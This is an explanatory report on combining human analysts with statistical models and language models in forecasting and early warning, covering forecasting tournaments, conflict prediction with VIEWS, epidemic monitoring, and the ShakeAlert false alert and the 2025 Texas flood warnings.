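A simple way to keep judgements independent is to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, review research showing that social influence makes people's errors more alike, and that when people answer in turn, early opinions can lock a group into a wrong answer. Separate estimates also let the chair see who disagrees most and may therefore know something the others don't. Officers conferring over a missile alarm may not have time to write estimates, and doing so cannot restore independence if everyone has already read the same summary.

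Another method is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Betts counts this among the "mixed blessings" that create new problems while solving old ones. Colleagues may discount the objections because they know the advocate is playing a part, yet still feel they have considered the other side. Sincere dissent may not change a decision either. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior American diplomat, wrote a memorandum opposing escalation in Vietnam. A magazine later printed it as "the prophecy the President rejected".

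Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed at the CIA, asks analysts to list several explanations and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Even striking evidence does not help them choose if it fits every explanation equally well. Applying the method to the carriers' radio silence should have shown that it fitted a fleet at sea as well as a fleet in port. Support for the method rests more on this logic than on controlled tests, which have not shown a clear gain in accuracy. Like the Pearl Harbor model, the method can compare only the explanations on the list.

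Statistical pooling uses a formula to produce the final estimate, either by averaging everyone's probabilities or by giving more weight to people with better records. Many formulas also extremise, which means moving the average closer to 0 or 100 per cent. If five people each have different evidence and each puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, the combined evidence may justify a much higher figure. If they all have the same evidence, 70 per cent is already right and extremising makes the group overconfident. The right adjustment therefore depends on how independent their evidence is, which can't be determined from the estimates alone.

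### A tournament for people and statistical models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested pooling forecasts from people and machines in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The first trial, in 2018, covered more than 150 questions (Beger and Ward, 2018, *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*). The second ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions, on subjects including battle deaths, flu cases and the price of petrol in Nairobi.

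Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) report in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* how their system, SAGE, performed in the second trial. They randomly divided 547 paid volunteers into three groups. The first saw charts of past data where available, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model. The competition's organisers separately ran a control group of 538 people who had neither charts nor models.

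The organisers used Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The best official SAGE method scored 0.3065, about 10 per cent lower than the 0.3398 scored by the best method using the control group alone. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page reports the same improvement for the programme.

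Very little of that improvement came from adding machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a better formula for combining people's forecasts produced 31 per cent of it. Adding the SAGE volunteers' forecasts to the control group's brought the total to 97 per cent, and the models supplied the last 3 per cent. The models may also have helped indirectly, since many of the SAGE volunteers had seen them. But some of the gain may have come from having more forecasters, because the winning method pooled both groups and so had about twice as many people as the control group.

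In SAGE, pooled forecasts from people who had seen a model's forecast scored 6 per cent better than pooled forecasts from people who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among individuals, only the most skilled forecasters benefited from seeing the model's forecast, and average forecasters with access to it did no better than the control group. A half-hour training course, which included advice on when to trust a model, improved accuracy.

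The models' main advantage was that they could answer many questions without more people. When the researchers randomly removed forecasters from the pool, accuracy fell less if the pool included the models. The winning method gave a model's forecast the same weight as eight average forecasters on questions with a clear series of past data, and the same weight as four on other questions. A monitoring centre with few analysts and hundreds of countries and diseases to cover might gain more from being able to answer more questions than from a slightly better score on each one.

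### When people and machines make different mistakes

People and models in the tournament tended to do badly on different questions. The correlation between the scores of the best model and the best pool of human forecasts was only 0.3. Averaging human and model forecasts can therefore cancel some errors, even if nobody knows beforehand which will be right. Benjamin and colleagues found no clear pattern that people could have used to predict this.

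Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a simple way to use such differences. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The table shows how often this procedure would be right if each person were right 70 per cent of the time and all errors were independent.

| AI alone | Majority vote of three people | Person and AI, with a second person if they disagree |
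|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 78% | 78% |
| 80% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% |

The procedure beats both alternatives when the AI is somewhat better than a person, but not when the AI is far better. In the third row, the procedure needs the second person in only 38 per cent of cases. On six real datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements.

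Correlated errors reduce the benefit. People's decisions tend to resemble other people's more than they resemble a machine's, so a slightly less accurate machine can be more useful than a third person. But if the person and the machine usually make the same mistakes, the procedure cannot beat both alternatives. Another drawback for warning is that nobody looks again when both overlook an attack. Lowering the machine's threshold would send more of these cases to the second person, but also cause more false alarms.

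Language models have become accurate enough to join such groups. *ForecastBench*, a continuously updated test of forecasting, uses as one of its standards the performance of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the automated system it introduces achieved results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' on this test, though it calls the test relatively easy. A 2024 study by Schoenegger and others, summarised in *Foresight Arena* (2026), found that twelve language models together matched a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament.

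Several language models may nevertheless be little better than one. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together the copies were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy. Models that judge text also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

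These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance would predict because some questions are harder than others. Forecasting has a similar problem because some outcomes are partly unpredictable. Two people who independently give every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but the human figures come from other research, so the true gap could be smaller.

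If many analysts consult the same models, the analysts' errors may become more alike. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and found no clear sign that the forecasts had moved towards the models' answers except where both were moving towards the truth. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy the models than a busy analyst might.

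### What scored questions leave out

Tournaments need questions with a deadline, a list of possible answers and a source that will settle the result. The Nairobi petrol question, for example, specified which database would supply the price and when the organisers would check it. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what is worth asking. A tournament in November 1941 could have shown who was best at estimating the chance of an attack on Manila Bay, but it would have produced no forecasts about Hawaii unless someone had thought to ask about it.

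Most of the questions, such as those about currencies or influenza, also involve no opponent trying to mislead the forecasters. And forecasters in a tournament only have to give a probability, whereas people who issue a warning still have to persuade a leader who may not want to believe it.

Average scores are also insensitive to the rare events that matter most in warning. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he was "only wrong twice". Suppose a tournament asks about 1,000 possible attacks and only one occurs. One forecaster gives every attack a probability of zero. Another gives 5 per cent to each of 20 attacks, including the one that occurs, and zero to the rest. Their squared errors total 1 and 0.95, so both look almost perfect when averaged over 1,000 questions, although only the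 second forecaster has given anyone a reason to move a fleet.

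## What analysts do with machine output in conflict and epidemic monitoring

Analysts who monitor conflicts or epidemics have to find questions as well as answer them, whereas forecasters in a tournament answer questions that somebody else has written. Analysts often search for their questions in more machine output than anyone could read in full. They have days or months for this work, so they can gather evidence that the software didn't have.

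Their work divides into seven jobs, although one person may do several of them.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | News feeds, official data, sensor readings | A list of sources for the software to collect | A district with no reporters looks peaceful |
| Removing duplicates and rumours | Thousands of raw reports | One entry for each event | Copies of one story look like separate evidence |
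| Verifying | An unconfirmed event | A confirmed, rejected or open case | The only people who could confirm it have a reason to deny it |
| Adding local knowledge | A score or a confirmed event | Facts that the data lack | The analyst adds something the software has already counted |
| Overriding or annotating a score | The score and the analyst's own evidence | A new score, or a note on how to read the old one | Nobody records the reason, so nobody learns whether the change helped |
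| Writing the assessment | All the evidence so far | A judgement, its probability and the grounds for it | An average hides a small chance of disaster |
| Taking it to someone who can act | The assessment | A decision, which may be to wait | It reaches officials who have no money or authority to respond |

Epidemic monitoring illustrates well the first three jobs, in which analysts shape the evidence before anyone scores it. Conflict forecasting shows more of what analysts do once they have a score.

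### From raw reports to a confirmed outbreak

The first signs of an outbreak often appear in news stories or on social media before official monitoring picks them up. *Human-AI collaboration in Early Warning Systems* (Sheikh, Jain and Shah, 2025) describes software that collects such text from Google Search, news feeds, Twitter/X and Reddit. The software converts every item to the same format, records its source, removes duplicates and groups similar items. A language model then labels and summarises the groups and answers an analyst's questions, with links to the passages it used. In one example, the software separated alerts about H5N1 bird flu from general health advisories and picked out small details, such as confirmations in Durango.

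An analyst can use the links to check a summary against the original text. This should expose any detail the language model invented, but it can't show that the original report was true.

The software finds duplicates by hashing, which turns each text into a short code. Identical texts get the same code, so exact copies are easy to delete. But changing a single word normally changes the code, so hashing misses stories that an editor has shortened or translated. If a health ministry announces four cases of pneumonia and forty websites rewrite the announcement, an analyst who sees forty reports may think the evidence is strong, although it all comes from one ministry. Grouping similar texts helps, but it can also merge two outbreaks into one, because bulletins from two districts about the same disease may use nearly the same words.

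To verify a report, an analyst needs an independent source, such as a hospital or a laboratory. In the World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, software collects public reports, analysts pick out those that could indicate a threat, and WHO staff seek confirmation from the country concerned and assess the risk. A government may be slow to confirm an outbreak that could hurt its trade and tourism, so analysts should not treat an unconfirmed report as false.

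Assessing the risk is separate from deciding whether the report is true. An unconfirmed cluster of illness among nurses may justify sending a team at once, because it could mean that the disease spreads from person to person, whereas a confirmed case of a familiar disease may need no response.

Each step also loses some real outbreaks. If removing duplicates, filtering for relevance, a first reading and verification each keep 90 per cent of them, only about 66 per cent get through all four. A monitoring centre that records only what its analysts verified will not notice the missing third. Supervisors can look for it by checking a random sample of discarded items. If they check 300 and find nothing real, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all discarded items were real, which could still be as many as 100 in 10,000.

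### Turning news into conflict data

Conflict forecasters also depend on news reports, both as evidence of past violence and to score their forecasts. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, conclude from earlier research that event records are reasonably accurate about the location and death toll of the violence they record. It is much harder to find out how much violence goes unreported. If the last journalist leaves a district, the number of recorded attacks may fall while the real number rises, and a model trained on those records will forecast calm. An analyst who knows that the journalist has left can correct for this, but the software lacks that information unless someone enters it.

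Adding more data does not necessarily improve forecasts. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) cautions against assuming that widely used data sets are useful for forecasting. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that data on poverty or political institutions usually change too slowly to show when violence will start, even if they help to show where it is likely.

The same difference appears in INFORM, an international framework for measuring the risk of humanitarian crises. Its Risk Index combines 80 indicators of hazards, vulnerability and the capacity to cope. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) describes a separate product, INFORM Warning, which is for detecting emerging crises and prompting early action. An analyst who wants to know what has changed this month needs evidence that changes faster than a structural index. That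 evidence also takes more judgement to interpret, because a sudden change may be a passing disturbance or a fault in the data.

Language models now help turn news into data. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) reports on a meeting in Berlin where researchers showed language models extracting conflict events from historical news in several languages. Other researchers had built data sets from information issued by governments. An event record might need a date, a place, two opposing groups and a number of deaths. If the software gets each of these five details right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, about 77 per cent of its records will be completely correct.

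Participants at the symposium proposed having people check and label events. They also worried about AI-generated material in the sources and the decline of local journalism. Checkers may catch an event that the software has placed in the wrong town, but they will find it harder to catch an invented event that several websites have copied, unless they can reach someone in the town where it supposedly happened.

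### What VIEWS predicts

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a conflict-forecasting system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it publishes forecasts, up to three years ahead, of the number of people killed in fighting that involves a government, as counted by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Its inputs include past violence, social and economic data, climate, geography and political institutions. The forecasts cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares that are about 55 kilometres wide near the equator.

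For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan. The Ukraine forecast was less than half the 59,600 deaths already recorded there in 2025, partly because the model allows for the possibility that the war will end and partly because its forecasts tend to be conservative. A forecast that averages over a war continuing and a war ending may be far from the number of deaths in either case.

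The Sudan forecast shows why annotation matters. It had more than doubled in a month but was still lower than the roughly 7,200 deaths recorded there so far in 2025, so a reader who compared it only with that total might have expected the war to ease. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, left the number unchanged but told readers to compare it with the previous month's forecast, and called it "a clear warning bell" for anyone working on Sudan.

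PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Many wars last for years, so these results are hard to judge without knowing how many countries the previous year's list would have got right.

The developers of VIEWS also told OECD OPSI, which catalogues innovations in government, that the system typically predicts 95 per cent of country-months in conflict "with only 35% false positives". This could mean that 35 per cent of its warnings are false, in which case 65 per cent are true. It could also mean that 35 per cent of peaceful country-months produce a warning. In that case, only about 29 per cent of warnings would be true if deaths occurred in about 13 per cent of country-months, roughly the share in VIEWS's global data.

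### How well the models do against simple rules

VIEWS has invited other researchers to compete on the same data. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. The teams used data up to April 2024 to predict each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and also made test forecasts for 2018 to 2023.

The organisers asked for a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, because a single number can hide the risk that matters most. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 99 per cent chance of none gives an average of 1.2 deaths. Someone who saw only that average might expect a minor clash and overlook the possibility of a massacre.

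Mittermaier and colleagues entered a model that first estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given square in a given month, and then estimates how many would die if there were violence. The model produces 1,000 possible outcomes for the square. If the probability of violence is 3 per cent, it takes 30 of these outcomes from the second estimate and sets the other 970 to zero.

The main score in the contest is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

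CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. If a forecast gives a single number, its score is the size of its error.

The table compares the Munich researchers' main model with three simple rules, using average scores for Africa and the Middle East. Lower scores are better. The first rule always predicts no deaths. The second uses the past year's monthly death counts in a square as the range of possible outcomes, and the third adds the counts from the neighbouring squares.

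| Year | Munich model | No deaths anywhere | Past year, same square | Past year, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 |

The model had the best score every year, but in 2021 and 2022 it was less than 2 per cent better than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. That forecast is hard to beat because in the training data fewer than 0.4 per cent of squares had any deaths in an average month. The jump in the scores after 2020 is almost no evidence about the model's skill, because across the six years its score correlated almost perfectly with the number of people killed.

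A small improvement in the score can still represent useful information. The two tournament forecasters, for example, had almost equal scores, although only one had given the attack any chance. Mittermaier and colleagues also concluded from a simulation that small differences in these scores probably reflect sizeable differences in quality.

In a country-by-country comparison, the simple rules had an advantage in countries without violence, but the models clearly did better in countries and years with some violence. The second result is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out cases where a model predicted violence that did not occur. Leaving out those cases would also favour a forecaster who predicted war everywhere.

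The real forecasts were a harder test, since nobody could have adjusted a model to fit the results. In February 2025, PRIO reported that one of its own simple benchmarks, Conflictology, was ahead of every team at both the country and subnational levels. Conflictology is the rule in the table that uses only the past year's death counts. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models ranked first among the contributions at the subnational level, though that ranking may not include the benchmarks. Combining models can also help. In VIEWS's earlier contest, a pool of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry, according to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*.

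### New wars and continuing ones

Much of the accuracy of conflict models comes from the tendency of violence to continue where it has begun. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that the local and regional history of violence is consistently the most powerful predictor. HydraNet, which uses only the pattern of past violence, outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence tested, even though VIEWS also used political and economic data.

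That measure, average precision, summarises the share of warnings that prove true at different thresholds. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that the average precision of its model, HydraNet, fell from about 0.6 to below 0.25 by the end of the forecast period. A planner should put much less weight on a forecast for a distant month than on one for next month, even if both appear on the same map.

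Past violence is little help in predicting the first attack in a peaceful place. In a slide presentation, Hegre (2023) listed good performance in current conflicts as a strength of VIEWS and described forecasting the onset of conflict as "very hard". He also noted that most violence occurs in current conflicts, so a model can earn a good average score while missing most new wars. In VIEWS's earlier contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Hegre and colleagues note that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

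*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that models built on past violence cannot predict when a new conflict will begin or an old one will end. It tries to improve on these models by using news text about the groups involved. This may help if tension appears in the news before the first deaths do, but forecasters then depend on someone reporting that tension.

Mittermaier and colleagues give examples of both missed deaths and false alarms. In a square in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the model's possible outcomes were zero deaths, but a significant number of people died. The false alarms usually came from squares close to an active conflict, where the model correctly rated the area as dangerous but could not predict which squares would have fighting. It was generally better at predicting where people would die than when.

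On the border between Kenya and Somalia, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares in the first half of 2023, but only seven squares reached that level. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which reports this example, describes the forecast as close to a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The paper's own model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight squares. Because this is a single example from a paper promoting a rival model, it is evidence that VIEWS can fail in this way, but not of how often it does.

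These weaknesses suggest where an analyst could be most useful. During a war, the forecast already reflects much of what is known about the general level of violence, so an analyst might add most by identifying which town or road is in danger. In a peaceful country, the forecast is usually close to zero whether or not a crisis is building, so an analyst has to look for evidence elsewhere.

Analysts may also know about events more recent than the model's data. The VIEWS contest had a two-month gap between the last data and the first month of the forecast. Suppose the model gives a 2 per cent chance of an outbreak in July, and in June an analyst learns that the army has cancelled all leave. If such a cancellation is five times as likely before an outbreak as at other times, the probability rises to about 9 per cent. But if the model's data already included the cancellation, the analyst should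 leave the figure at 2 per cent. To avoid counting evidence twice, analysts need to know what data the model used and when those data ended.

### What a language model adds to a forecast

A language model can read recent news, so it might be able to do this updating by itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4, first released in 2023, could predict if conflict in five countries would escalate, de-escalate, stay stable or be absent in the coming month. In one experiment the model used only what it had learned in training, and in the other the researchers also gave it outside information.

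| Country | Correct, training only | Correct, with added information |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 27% | 27% |
| Sudan | 75% | 73% |
| Somalia | 17% | 14% |
| Israel | 41% | 38% |
| Iran | 47% | 34% |

The added information did not raise the share of correct answers in any country. Even the good result for Sudan is misleading, because the other scores reported for Sudan in the first experiment are exactly what a program would get by giving the most common answer every month. More recent models are much more capable, so the figures are weak evidence of what a language model could do now. The Sudan result still shows why it is useful to compare any such forecaster with a rule that always gives the same answer.

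### Joining forecasts to regional expertise

Germany has brought modellers and officials together in several ways. The Center for Crisis Early Warning, where Mittermaier works, is part of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. According to the center's *Participation at the VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2023), the German Foreign Office hosted the contest's workshop in Berlin. In September 2025 the Foreign Office and the center ran the symposium, which drew more than 120 people from governments, universities, international organisations and companies. Some seminars combined forecasting exercises with practical data analysis, and one looked at how forecasts could help organisations plan budgets and put supplies in place before a crisis.

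Participants at the symposium said that data from local communities significantly improved the accuracy of forecasts. They also said that cyber incidents alone seldom give enough warning, and that analysts should compare them with satellite images, intelligence reports and behavioural evidence. These are sensible ways to combine a model with expert knowledge, but the symposium report gives no figures showing how much they help.

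PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a UN fund, states that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, but that political sensitivities usually prevent VIEWS from finding out how. A regional specialist in Berlin might use a forecast to choose which country to study, or might look at it only after writing an assessment. The forecast would influence the specialist's judgement much more in the first case, but VIEWS would count both as use.

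The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) has worked with PRIO and Uppsala to extend VIEWS to the Arab states. ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the system as complementing, not replacing, the qualitative assessments made by the UN and its member states. ESCWA values the depth of expert analysis but says that relying on it alone risks basing important decisions on "selective or insufficient data". A model applies the same method to every country, including those no expert is currently worried about, but an expert can consider a local agreement or rivalry that no data set records.

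The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with VIEWS on a conflict index for a fund that would release money before a food crisis. The fund's procedure would use the forecasts automatically as far as feasible, which would prevent officials from ignoring a warning or delaying a decision. But if the index depends heavily on past violence, the fund will probably respond better to a worsening war than to a new one. Letting an analyst trigger a payment on other evidence would reduce that weakness, though political pressure could then also affect who gets the money. The fund had not started work when PRIO wrote its report.

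PRIO also says that people find the forecasts hard to put in context without a threshold or baseline. A forecast of 1,900 deaths in Nigeria means little to an aid official who doesn't know how many people died there last year. VIEWS has been discussing automatic alerts of rising risk with the UN's humanitarian data service. Until such alerts exist, the analyst has to supply the comparison, as Hegre did for Sudan.

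Someone must also explain the forecasts to potential users. VIEWS researchers led a session for about a dozen participants, meant to help UN staff working on the peace process in Yemen. Apart from this session, PRIO reports that local and national organisations were little involved in designing or checking the forecasts, and it rates their overall involvement in its data as "slight". Local people are best placed to notice when a forecast for their district is wrong, but they therefore have few ways to correct it.

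### Do analysts improve the output?

Researchers have measured the accuracy of conflict models in detail, month by month and against simple rules, but have published much less about whether analysts make the forecasts more accurate. Participants at the Berlin symposium agreed that models cannot replace human judgement, and the symposium's report says that forecasts informed by regional knowledge were "often seen as more relevant and actionable". This is evidence of what practitioners prefer, but an assessment can seem more relevant because it names familiar people and places, even if its probability is no more accurate than the model's.

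Evidence about practical benefits is also thin. PRIO gives its project 5 out of 5 for strengthening its partners' capacity for early warning, but its reason is that VIEWS is a leading system that anyone can use for free. It gives itself 3 out of 5 for bringing earlier or better-targeted help to people in crises, and says it cannot find out what decisions organisations make from the forecasts. People downloaded the project's data sets more than 5,500 times from the UN's humanitarian data service in 2025, which shows interest but not whether they used the data.

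The closest measured evidence comes from an American forecasting tournament, in which adding more people's forecasts improved accuracy far more than adding statistical models. But those forecasters answered fixed questions rather than adjusting a monthly conflict score, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a foreign ministry.

An early-warning office could test its analysts with fairly little effort. It would save the model's forecast before anyone changed it, record the analyst's forecast and the reason for any change, and later score both forecasts against what happened. It should score continuing wars and new ones separately, because an analyst might improve the forecasts for one and worsen them for the other. It should also include the forecasts that analysts left unchanged, to see whether analysts recognise which forecasts need changing.

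New wars are so rare that such a test would take years. If the model predicted three of ten new wars and the analysts predicted five, the difference could easily be luck. The office would also have to count the analysts' false alarms. It could get useful evidence sooner by scoring the analysts' reasons as well as their results. If analysts often raise a forecast because of troop movements, for example, the office can check how often violence has followed similar movements.

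## Public alerts and the time left for a human check

Conflict analysts can spend months finding out whether their changes improve a forecast. Public alerts leave far less time for a human check, and the time available determines whether a person can approve an alert before it goes out or can only cancel it afterwards.

### Earthquakes, where software sends the alert

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P waves are weaker and travel at about 6 kilometres a second near the surface. S waves usually shake the ground much harder, but travel at only about 3.5 kilometres a second. Earthquake early warning systems detect the first P waves close to the source and send an alert, which can reach more distant places before the S waves do.

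The software first looks for a sudden rise in shaking at each station and checks whether the arrival times at several stations fit a single source. It then estimates the magnitude from the size and frequency of the first few seconds of P waves. This estimate is rough because a long fault can go on breaking for a minute or more, and the first seconds of a great earthquake may look like those of a smaller one. The software revises the estimate as more data arrive. Finally, it predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each place and alerts phones where the prediction exceeds a threshold that people set beforehand. A low threshold sends alerts for shaking that many people would barely feel, while a high one can delay the alert until the magnitude estimate has grown large enough.

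The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert for California, Oregon and Washington. The system needs data from at least four sensors, placed about 20 kilometres apart, before it triggers an alert, according to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). Suppose an earthquake starts 10 kilometres down and the fourth-nearest station is 20 kilometres from the epicentre, the point on the surface directly above. The P waves reach that station after nearly four seconds. If calculation and delivery take another three, phones sound about seven seconds after the earthquake begins. The table compares this with a system in which a duty officer spends 15 seconds checking the alert first.

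| Distance from epicentre | S waves arrive after | Warning, software alone | Warning, with officer's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 seconds | None | None |
| 50 km | 15 seconds | 8 seconds | None |
| 100 km | 29 seconds | 22 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 200 km | 57 seconds | 50 seconds | 35 seconds |

The officer's 15-second check widens the circle that gets no warning from a radius of about 22 kilometres to about 76, making its area nearly twelve times as large. Except in a very large earthquake, most of the dangerous shaking falls within that circle, so the places that would still get a warning are mostly those that need it least. The officer would also learn little in 15 seconds, because the only evidence would be the traces the software had already measured. People contribute more by deciding in advance how many stations must have consistent readings before an alert goes out and which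 signals the software should reject.

### The false alert in Nevada

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to Reuters, phones sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that, to his knowledge, the system had never made this kind of mistake before, although it had overestimated the magnitude or depth of real earthquakes.

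USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software misread data from five stations near the California-Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres, one had a faulty seismometer, and one in a city picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

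Five stations seemed to agree, but only three separate faults had caused their readings. Suppose each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a large false reading in any minute. If these errors are independent, four particular stations will all give false readings in the same minute about once in a trillion minutes. If a single fault, just as likely, affects three of the four at once, this will happen about once in a million minutes, or about every two years. A rule that requires four stations to agree is much weaker when several share a communications link.

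Round-the-clock staff checked the data after the alert went out and found that the alert was false, Fox 5 DC reports. The USGS cancelled it several minutes after sending it, according to Fang's *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (2025). The agency announced the cancellation in a post on X, which 2 News Nevada (2025) reproduced. By then most people could have worked out that the alert was false because they had felt no shaking, and S waves from Carson City would have taken only about 80 seconds to reach the Bay Area. False earthquake alerts do limited harm partly because people can disprove them so quickly.

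The cause of the error became a political dispute. California's governor linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Department of the Interior called the cause "purely technical", according to a press account on Rep. Kevin Mullin's official website. The faults the USGS lists are technical, but late maintenance can cause such faults, so the list does not show whether the cuts contributed.

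In January 2026 the USGS was working to change how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping the alerts extremely fast. These aims conflict. For example, the software could check whether more distant stations had also recorded the earthquake, much as test-ban analysts ask which stations should have detected an explosion. But P waves take about three seconds to travel each additional 20 kilometres, and waiting for them would shorten every town's warning by that much in every real earthquake.

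### Tsunami and flood duty staff

In the Californian tsunami warning of December 2024, duty staff did most of their checking after the warning was in force. Checking at that stage could shorten a false alarm but not prevent one, and it did not delay the warning to the nearest towns. When the earthquake is on the far side of an ocean, staff can wait for gauges to measure the wave before they decide whether to evacuate anyone.

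Flood forecasters usually exercise more judgement before an alert goes out. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) describes how this works in central Texas. A river forecast centre in Fort Worth forecasts river levels but cannot alert the public. Meteorologists at the Austin/San Antonio office, which covers 33 counties, combine these forecasts with weather models, radar, and rain and river gauges. They then decide whether to issue an alert, which area it should cover, and what severity to give it.

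A forecaster can notice that a gauge has stopped working, or infer a flood from rain that fell where there is no gauge. These checks take minutes, and a flash flood may leave little time for them.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

The Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, in the early hours of 4 July 2025, at the start of a holiday weekend. At least 135 people died in the region, 117 of them in Kerr County. The inspector general's review gives the times of the main alerts.

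| Time | Event | Alert sent to phones? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch for eight counties | No |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning for an area including Hunt | Yes |
| About 3:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | |
| 3:19 and 3:33 a.m. | River flood warnings for Hunt and Kerrville | No |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area | Yes |
| 5:10 a.m. | River peaks at Hunt, at 37.5 feet | |
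| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency from Hunt through Kerrville | Yes |
| About 6:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville | |

A public warning depends on someone forecasting the danger, issuing the warning, and getting it to people who then act on it.

Forecasters identified the danger but underestimated the rain. The flood watch predicted up to 7 inches in isolated places, and as much as 12 fell (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The state's emergency management chief, W. Nim Kidd, complained that no forecast had predicted that much rain (OPB, 2025). Meteorologists quoted in Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025) called the warnings timely. Both views have merit, because forecasters can correctly warn a region of flash floods without knowing which valley will get the most rain.

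The lowest level of flash flood warning does not go to phones. Because floods are so common in the area, the Austin/San Antonio office had already decided to give all its flash flood warnings a higher damage rating, so that every one would be sent to phones. That may encourage the cry-wolf effect, but on 4 July it gave Hunt an estimated 106 minutes' notice.

The forecasters then had trouble tracking the river's level. The river's South Fork had no gauges upstream of Hunt. Data from the gauge at Hunt arrived every 15 minutes, after a delay of six or seven minutes, so a reading could be 22 minutes old. At the average rate of rise between 3:00 and 5:10 a.m., the river could have risen more than four feet in that time. The staff began calling county officials at about 3:38 to ask what they could see, but did not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the emergency management coordinator until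 6:19. At 4:03, without an eyewitness report, they declared an emergency based on radar and rain gauges. This human judgement was useful, but it came an hour after the river had reached flood stage.

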